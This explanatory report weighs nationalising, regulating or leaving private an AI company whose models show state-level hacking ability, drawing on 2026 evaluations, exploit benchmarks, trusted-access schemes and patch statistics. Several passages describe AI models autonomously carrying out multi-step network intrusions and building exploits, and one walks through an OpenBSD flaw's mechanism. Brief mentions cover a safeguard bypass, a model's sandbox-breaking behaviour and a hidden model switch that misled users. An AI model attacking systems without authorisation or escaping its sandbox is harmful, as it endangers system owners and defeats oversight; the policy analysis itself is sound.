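# Whether an AI company with state-level hacking capability should be nationalised, regulated or left private

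## The question and the choices

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that it did not plan to put on general sale. Mythos Preview is a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write prose and computer code. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to hack, but the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its researchers had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

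Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Its terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic had been talking to US officials about the model, and government bodies were among the outside groups that tested it, but the company itself made the decision and chose the users. In a footnote to its *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, Anthropic said that even its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous models, had not required it to hold the model back.

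Gordon Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, called Mythos the first AI model that a developer had restricted because of its destructive potential in cybersecurity. He also wrote that only the AI industry, not the government, could now contain the risk. A private company had acquired something close to a state-level offensive capability. Such a capability means being able to find and exploit flaws in well-defended, widely used software at a scale or skill that people used to associate with intelligence agencies. Should a government take over such a company, regulate it, or leave it alone? The answer depends on what there is to take over, so this report defines the technical terms first.

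### Flaws, repairs and weights

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, and many organisations run firewalls on it. When an OpenBSD machine sends data over the internet, it numbers every byte, and the receiving computer reports which ranges of bytes have arrived so that the sender need only resend the gaps. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake in the code that reads those reports. The code checks that the end of a reported range is plausible but does not check the start. An attacker can therefore report a range that starts about two billion away from any real byte number. OpenBSD compares two numbers by subtracting them, and at that distance the result is too large for its 32-bit format and has the wrong sign. OpenBSD then treats the start of the range as both lower than the gap and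 higher than everything received so far. It deletes the only entry in its list of gaps, and the machine crashes when it tries to attach a new entry to the deleted one.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. The crafted report and the procedure for sending it make up an exploit. The people who maintain OpenBSD did not know about the mistake for 27 years, which made it a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about and that has no fix yet. Anthropic told the maintainers, and they wrote a patch, a corrected piece of code. Every owner of an OpenBSD machine still has to install the patch, and until they do, the machine remains open to a flaw that attackers can now read about.

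This flaw only lets an attacker crash a machine. Anthropic's researchers also reported a chain of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, that lets someone with an ordinary user account take complete control of the computer.

The same knowledge of a software flaw can help a maintainer write a patch or an attacker write an exploit. By Carlini and colleagues' count, more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched in April. So Anthropic held a powerful model and, as a by-product, a private list of unpatched flaws in other people's software.

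The model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Most customers don't have the weights. They send text to a server and get text back, so the developer can refuse a request, watch for misuse or close an account. None of this works against someone who has copied the weights, because that person can run the model on machines the developer doesn't control.

Access through a server also lets a developer sell the same model with different levels of safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Both are "Mythos-class", meaning that their underlying cyber capability at least matches that of the April model. Less than three months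 earlier, Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough.

### Five rights inside the word "control"

People who argue about who should control such a model often have different powers in mind. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* breaks "nationalization" into custody, release authority, access controls and ultimate decision rights. For a model that can hack, it helps to add ownership to this list and to treat the decision to attack separately.

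*Ownership* is the right to the company's profits and to appoint the people who run it. Owners can normally get the other rights by choosing the management, but a law or a contract can take those rights away without changing who owns the shares. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

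*Custody* means physical and technical possession of the weights, and the duty to guard them. Anthropic probably does not have sole custody even now. Its partners can use Mythos Preview through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the security of those companies may matter too.

*Release authority* is the power to decide when a model becomes available and whether it goes to nobody outside the company, a vetted group, or everyone. Anthropic still exercises it, and paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But the US government had already temporarily restricted access to Fable 5 in June, without owning any shares in the company. Release authority does not cover a company's internal use of a model. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos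 Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the company formally announced it.

*Selection of users* is the narrower job of picking which organisations or people get the restricted version. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so and set the conditions they had to meet. By October, security professionals could apply for one of three tiers of access. The general name for such arrangements is trusted access. So far, the seller has mostly decided who counts as trusted.

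*Authority over offensive use* is the right to order the model against someone else's systems without that person's consent. The definition mentions consent because defenders attack computers too. A bank, for example, may use the model to break into its own network to find weaknesses, while an intelligence agency may use much the same technique to look for ways into a foreign network without permission. The Cairo Review relays press reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos by early June to identify vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. If those reports are right, a state agency chose the target for a tool that a company owned. A supplier can still claim a say over what its military customers do. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* recounts a contract dispute with the Pentagon in which Anthropic did so.

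Under four simplified arrangements, the rights would fall roughly as follows.

| Right | Private control | Regulation | Soft nationalisation | Full nationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders, perhaps with a minority state stake | State |
| Custody of the weights | Company | Company, to a legal standard | Company, perhaps with copies in state facilities | State or its contractor |
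| Release authority | Company | Company, but a regulator can block | Company on paper; the state can delay or stop | State |
| Selection of users | Company | Company, within legal limits | Company and state | State |
| Authority over offensive use | State agencies, if the company agrees to supply them | State agencies, within limits that the law sets for both sides | State, which may override the company's objections | State |

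Writers use "soft nationalisation" to mean different things. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses it for equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. In the Cairo Review, it means that the state steers companies that stay in private hands. In the broad sense, which covers both, it is state direction of a privately owned company through contracts, orders, controls or minority stakes. "Nationalisation" alone means transferring a company, or a controlling share of it, to state ownership.

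### From private control to state ownership

No real case fits one column of the table perfectly. The columns mark points on a scale of how many of the five rights the state holds, and many arrangements are possible between them.

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 lies near the private end of the range. A slightly stronger option lets the state examine a model but not decide whether it is released. A US executive order of June 2026 takes this approach. It rejects a licensing system and sets up a voluntary 30-day route for companies to give the federal government access to a model before release. Binding duties go further. The European Union's AI Act, as Just Security describes it, obliges providers of general-purpose models to document what their models can do and to take steps against systemic risks. A stricter law could require a permit for each release.

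A state that goes further than requiring permits begins to take part in a company's operations. The Cairo Review lists classified development work, secure facilities for selected models and government-directed allocation of capacity among the possible steps, and treats seizing the company as a serious option only if these fail or a crisis intervenes. On that account, the United States is not close to formal nationalisation, but soft nationalisation has already begun. Beijing has less need to own China's AI companies because it can steer them through model registration, data rules and the allocation of computing power.

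State shareholdings are hard to place on this scale. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* discusses state stakes of 1, 2 or 5 percent, which companies might accept as a kind of political insurance. A public fund with 5 percent of Anthropic would share in any dividends but probably could not stop a model release, whereas a licensing agency could do so without owning any shares. Even a 50 percent stake, which Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed for the large AI companies, would not settle who guards the weights or who picks the users, unless the law creating the stake did.

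Because the rights can be transferred separately, the three options can be combined. Nationalisation and regulation are alternatives only for someone who has already decided which right matters most. A legislature could leave a company with its shareholders and give a public agency the power to block its models. It could let the company sell a filtered version to the public while officials decide who receives the unfiltered one. It could also buy the company outright and hire a contractor to run it, so that the state owned the weights and private employees guarded them. A regulator could then still inspect the state's laboratory, if the law gave it enough independence.

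Some of the rights could also go to a body that is neither the company nor an ordinary government department. In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent third party, with members from the private and public sectors, might be the ideal home for such large cybersecurity projects in the medium term. Anthropic did not propose to hand over release authority or custody.

### Who wants what

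Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, would leave AI to competitive markets and deal with its harms through broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation.

WPXI reported on 30 November that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep private ownership but require testing by government agencies or testers they license. He would also allow the training or deployment of models to be blocked if their safety has not kept up with their capability. *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he had already told CBS in September that he was uneasy about private companies building AI, though he preferred joint governance to sole government control.

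Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the state to take all of them and pay the owners nothing. He sees the Defense Production Act as the means, a 1950 US law that lets the president require firms to prioritise government orders and supply information. Whether that law could support a seizure is a separate question. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, from Schneier on Security, argues that the government should turn the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially.

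Chris Lehane, head of global affairs at Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, has suggested an international mechanism modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. His proposal might include China.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns against concentrating power in a few companies and US agencies. It favours putting government money and attention into repairing the weak systems that make AI-assisted attacks so dangerous, whichever of these options is chosen and whoever ends up holding the models.

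## What the models can do and how long one company stays ahead

Anthropic's models are very good at breaking software but less proven against a network that someone is actively defending, and the company was alone in the lead for less than five months. Government testers, rival companies and software maintainers have produced a good deal of evidence on both points since April 2026. This evidence matters because proposals to single out Anthropic usually assume that its models can do what only intelligence agencies could do before, and that no other company has anything like them.

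### A simulated break-in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built a practice network called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network with about 20 machines and deliberate weaknesses. Testers place a model inside the network and direct it to attack. The model must complete a chain of 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance and ending with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

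Mythos Preview was the first model to reach the end. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version, which did better. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), this is the version Anthropic gave to its partners. The table combines the results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* with OpenAI's figure for one of its own models and a figure reported by TechInformed for Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

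| Model | Developer | Attempts that finished all 32 steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Anthropic | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Anthropic | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7 of 10 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 1 of 10 | TechInformed |

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 attempts rather than 3. With only ten attempts per model, a difference of one or two completions means little. The newer Mythos version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before.

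Mythos Preview stood out when it had to keep a long attack going, but the gap between models was smaller on short puzzles. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reported that it solved more than 85 percent of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven earlier models on AISI's ranges and found that multiplying the computing power spent on an attempt by a given factor raised performance by a roughly constant amount, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with a bigger budget can therefore get more out of the same model.

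The Last Ones, the network used in these tests, has no defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

There is less evidence about defended networks. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test by Booz Allen, a US government contractor. Part of the test was an intrusion into a defended network that used Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and machines. The firm gave the models no supporting tools and scored them from network logs rather than the models' own reports. Only Claude Mythos got from first access to full administrative control. This is the best evidence that the model can cope with some defences,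 though a result from one laboratory network is a poor guide to how it would do against a bank with security staff on duty overnight. If cheap additional software was enough to erase the ranking, as the article's title claims, then weaker models with good tools may be nearly as dangerous.

AISI also spent two weeks using a range of frontier models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own research platform, a defended cloud system. Its teams found several real problems, including a misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But the models had help from AISI's engineers, which a foreign intruder would not have had.

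### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a vulnerability and then build an exploit for it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence on both skills and came to a different conclusion about each.

The number of software flaws being found has risen sharply. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 271 fixes in its April release after using Mythos Preview, more than 20 times its monthly average. Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations published and found that the total was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May.

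It is unclear how much of this was due to the new model, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on them. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. That result is weaker evidence if the small models were given only the relevant code, because recognising a mistake in the right few lines is much easier than finding those lines in an operating system.

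A second reason for doubt comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over the code. As Epoch AI recounts, Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch judges that Mythos Preview may be as good as an elite human researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good. Its main advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious. Both help because people still have to check what a model reports.

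Epoch is much more confident about exploits. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

One of the best-known exploit results comes from a test on Firefox, in which Mythos Preview reportedly built a working exploit in 72.4 percent of attempts. The rate fell to under 5 percent when the testers left out two bugs that Mozilla had already patched. If those figures are right, the high score mostly shows that the model could exploit the same two bugs repeatedly.

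ExploitBench is less exposed to this problem because it covers 41 different vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns points for each stage it reaches, up to running arbitrary code. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, ran the test for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Mythos Preview earned 57.2 percent of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 40.7 percent. On a set of 285 hacking puzzles in the same report, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 70.5 to 65.6. So Anthropic had a real lead in building exploits, but not in all hacking tasks.

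### The models since April

On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the level of hacking ability that calls for the company's strongest safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

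OpenAI reported that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Those vulnerabilities might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent V8 flaws. In that test, Astra used two zero-days that OpenAI had not included. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the underlying computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

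These results are serious, and they involve the well-defended software that "state-level" refers to. But OpenAI graded its own model, and its definition mentions "many" systems, while these results cover only one browser and one operating system. The company had a reason not to exaggerate, since the rating required it to add safeguards and it had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

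On 5 November OpenAI gave selected customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and built working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 on the same testing system. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* adds that 588 of the 948 had been unknown, and warns that there has been little independent verification.

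The Firefox results have better outside support, because Mozilla itself rated the flaws as high severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 new flaws in the browser. Mozilla had by then been hardening Firefox with Anthropic's models for most of the year, so one company's models evidently miss flaws that a rival's can find. Whoever controls one company therefore does not control what a rival's model will find.

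Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model scored 89.6 percent on Anthropic's test of whether it could rediscover 1,829 already published vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, scored 81.3 percent. Because the flaws were public, a model may have read about some of them in training. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead, who had praised GPT-6 Cyber the week before, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery figures of its predecessor, Mythos 5.1.

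Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports a footnote from Anthropic that is more important for the question of control. Mythos 5.2 is roughly on par with Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for everyday tasks, on Anthropic's other security evaluations. So this level of ability is no longer limited to the Fable and Mythos lines.

### What an intelligence agency has besides exploits

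A government that wants to read a foreign ministry's mail must first decide which ministry and which officials are worth the risk. It needs to know what software the ministry runs and who has access to it. It also needs servers that are hard to trace back to it, and people who can maintain access for months and understand what they are reading. An intelligence agency also has legal authority to do what would be a crime for a private company.

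A model supplies none of the legal authority for a state hacking operation, and little of the target selection, network access or intelligence. In AISI's tests, people chose the target, told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The National Security Agency's reported work on Chinese networks presumably relied on the agency's own intelligence.

Some of this advantage is shrinking. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tested one of OpenAI's less restricted security models on a mock power plant and gave it almost no information about the site. According to Help Net Security, the model identified without help which machines belonged to the plant's physical equipment. It then found two zero-days in engineering software, which exposed the settings that decide when circuit breakers trip. An agency might once have needed an engineer or an informant to learn that much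 about a plant's layout. However, Dragos ran the test in a controlled laboratory, and the model started with access to the network.

"State-level" is therefore a fair description of what the best models can do to widely used software, but it overstates what a company can do just by owning one. Anthropic could not run an espionage service with Mythos alone. An existing intelligence agency could do more with the model than almost anyone else, and a criminal group with a copy could do the part of hacking that used to require rare specialists.

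### Anthropic's lead over OpenAI

In April, Anthropic reportedly expected other developers to catch up in 6 to 18 months. Goldstein, in an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that same month. On harder tests, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received was clearly better at exploits. Epoch explains that some people concluded the lead had never existed because of how the models were compared. Several early comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so a stronger model could not score much higher.

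That advantage did not last long. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported that a specialised OpenAI model had scored 85.6 percent on the CyberGym test, against 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. Epoch regards CyberGym as essentially saturated, so a gap of less than two points is weak evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's seven finishes on The Last Ones are better evidence that OpenAI had caught up, and by 1 September the company also had the results for Astra.

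Anthropic's lead, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, lasted between a few weeks and just under five months, depending on the test. The upper figure relies on OpenAI's own evaluation. Announcement dates are a rough guide, because both companies had their models in-house for some time before announcing them.

It is hard to tell which company is ahead now. In a table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3 percent on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, and GPT-6 Cyber scores 61 percent. According to a note under the table, the companies' scores come from different tasks, so the 15-point gap does not show that Anthropic is ahead.

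### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. No one can recall these open-weight models or enforce safeguards on them, so they matter more for control than a second American company does.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap by matching each open-weight model to an older closed model that performed similarly. The strongest open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks it did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated networks it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, but AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. CAISI ran its own tests and also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be on par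 with that of Opus 4.6.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, but about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. V4-Pro did not get as far, but at that price someone can afford many attempts. Safeguards were little obstacle in CAISI's tests, where GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits across ten tasks.

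If the gap of 4 to 7 months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar strength would arrive between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this calculation because AISI measured the gap before open-weight developers had to match April's jump in capability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The tests of Kimi K3 in July at least partly support the warning. K3 finished the 32-step network once, about three months after AISI first saw a model do so, and Moonshot then published the weights. On exploits, however, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, which summarises a newspaper report on the tests, gives its ExploitBench score as 32.2 percent, against 76.2 percent for the leading US models. Those models achieved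 arbitrary code execution in 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none.

The lead over downloadable models is probably longer for building exploits than for moving through a network full of known weaknesses, but it is still likely to be only months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June the leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

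### What a short lead does to a plan for one company

If Congress had set out in April to nationalise Anthropic because of what Mythos Preview could do, and had not finished by the end of August, OpenAI would have had the same ability by the time the state acquired it. The state could then take over OpenAI and each later company that caught up, but every takeover would mean a new fight. A law that covers every model above a certain level of ability deals with newcomers more easily, because it applies as soon as their models reach that level.

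Neither nationalisation nor licensing does much about Z.ai or Moonshot. The US government cannot nationalise a Chinese company, and a licence that binds American developers does nothing about the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. Washington could only try to delay the next model or to have the flaws it will find repaired before it appears. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, which is probably the most useful way to think of it. Control over the leading companies can protect this time by keeping their best models from being stolen or released too early, but it cannot extend the time for long if others are catching up on their own.

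Even a lead of a few months can matter a lot when the technology improves this fast. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its rival can. Both an intelligence agency and a team trying to patch a power grid before anyone attacks it would want that advantage.

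But no company kept the lead throughout 2026. Anthropic led in April, OpenAI had caught up by September, and in November the two released new security models within four days of each other. A government that bought one of the companies to stay ahead would be betting that that company would lead the next year. If both were willing to supply the government, it could contract with both and use whichever model was better, without owning either company.

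## Private control: how a company decides who gets access

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each set their own rules for who could use their best hacking models. Both got those models to defenders within weeks, sooner than any government programme. Repairs to security flaws have gone far more slowly. The companies can also change their rules whenever they like.

### Testing and the decision to withhold

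Anthropic first had to decide whether its own staff could safely use Mythos Preview. Early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model before wide internal use, to check that it would not damage the company's systems. The model passed, and Anthropic then assessed it under its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it publishes regular Risk Reports on its models. If the company releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must also publish a discussion of how the risks have changed.

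In the system card, Anthropic considered chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' wishes, and the automation of AI research. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The company tested hacking separately and held the model back because of those results. Its policy did not require this, so another company with the same policy and test results could have put the model on sale.

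### From 50 partners to 200

Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared the model, began with about 50 organisations. They used the model to look for flaws in their own code and to stage attacks on their own systems. Anthropic paid for much of this use at first. It then planned to charge partners $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens the model generated.

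In June Anthropic chose about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. It looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This rule favours software suppliers over their customers, so a company that writes the software for water pumps is a better candidate than a town that runs the pumps. That makes sense if the aim is to protect the most people while giving access to as few organisations as possible, but the town has to wait for its supplier.

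The US government was also involved in Anthropic's choice. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reported that in April the White House opposed a plan to expand access to about 120 organisations. An unnamed official cited the risk of misuse and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own access. Anthropic says the larger expansion in June followed weeks of close work with the US government and others.

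Companies monitor users and block misuse mainly with a classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers. Under the programme that Anthropic expanded in October, approved security professionals are blocked less often, and the Glasswing partners move to a tier called Specialized Access. Such controls depend on knowing who is using the system, and a small group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

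### OpenAI's verified users

OpenAI's scheme started from the individual user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced it in February, and on 14 April, a week after Glasswing, the company said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

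Users who prove their identity, partly through automated checks, get models that refuse fewer security requests. Those who give further proof of being defenders can apply for a higher tier. The highest tiers offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be more permissive and to help analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

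An identity check can show that someone works for a security firm, but not what that person will do with an exploit. OpenAI therefore warned that it might limit access where it could not see how customers used the model, such as when it kept no record of their requests or they reached it through another company's platform. Anthropic's partners can also use Mythos through other companies' clouds, so Anthropic may have the same difficulty.

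The two companies were closer in April than the contrast between 50 organisations and thousands of users suggests. GPT-5.4-Cyber was worse than Mythos at finding flaws, so each extra user added less risk, and OpenAI still released it first to a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI also kept its next specialised model to a limited preview, announced in May in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anthropic had opened a tiered application scheme by October. Both companies now sort users into tiers and keep the least restricted models for the people they trust most.

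### One model in two versions

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public. No law required Anthropic to first get anyone outside the company to agree that the safeguards had become strong enough.

According to the Stimson Center, Fable's filters screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers to copy its abilities. When a filter flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. At first Anthropic hid the switch in suspected cases of distillation. AI researchers objected that the company was misleading users, and on 11 June it apologised and made the switch visible.

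Defenders and attackers ask much the same questions, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers also blocks defenders, and loosening it for everyone helps attackers. Offering Mythos 5 separately lets Anthropic keep the filter strict for the public and relax it for people it has vetted. But the public version is only as safe as its filter, and three days after the release, news of a way round it led the government to order the suspension of both models.

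### From a found flaw to a repaired one

By 22 May, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs and protects many websites, found about 400 of them. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired. Public records can't show this either, because they leave out flaws that someone has found but not disclosed, as Epoch AI points out about its own counts.

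The low repair rates that critics quote come from a different search, in which Anthropic used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. These projects publish their code for anyone to use and often rely on volunteers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the results around the start of September for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. The scan had produced 26,153 findings of every severity. Anthropic had entered 10.5 percent of them in its public ledger and reported nearly all of those to maintainers, who had fixed 0.8 percent of the total. These rates do not apply to the partners' 10,000 flaws, which were counted separately and found in different software.

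Even the 0.8 percent is uncertain. Garrity counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, but Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched, which would be 1.6 percent. More recent figures come from the dashboard's November version, which also counts flaws that Anthropic's other Claude models found (Anthropic, 2026). The May figures for reports and patches come from a post published the next day that quotes the dashboard (Openwall, 2026).

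| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | Anthropic, Openwall |
| Around the start of September | 26,153 | about 2,500 | 202 or 421 | Garrity |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | Anthropic |

By November maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, up from 6 percent in May, but only 1.7 percent of everything the models had found. According to the dashboard, the number of patches grew by about half between September and November, but so did the number of possible flaws, so maintainers were not catching up.

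Many of these possible flaws will turn out to be minor or not worth fixing. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by November and judged 94 percent to be real. The 94 percent includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The models also exaggerate how serious flaws are. Garrity found that, among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude had rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3 percent that way. If the Glasswing partners relied on the model's ratings, their count of 10,000 serious flaws may also be too high.

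After a flaw is found, people do most of the work of getting it fixed. Someone at Anthropic or one of six outside firms reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The maintainer then has to understand the report, and design and release a patch that does not break anything else. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. It also said that some maintainers, already swamped with poor AI-written bug reports, had asked it to slow down.

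Anthropic can send findings to maintainers without checking them first, and had done so with 3,225 findings by November. This clears the company's queue by leaving volunteers to sort real flaws from false alarms.

Repairs go faster when the people who find a flaw own the code. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that used a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Most were companies fixing their own software, so they did not have to persuade outsiders to act. Repairs are therefore slowest in open-source code, which many organisations use and few pay to maintain. Yet at launch Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Recipients could use the credits to write patches as well as find flaws, but not to pay volunteers to review the patches.

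The delay also keeps Anthropic's private list of unpatched flaws long. By November outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. Even allowing for duplicates, the company probably knew of thousands of real flaws that the maintainers had not heard about. A state that took over Anthropic would inherit this list and the shortage of people to work through it.

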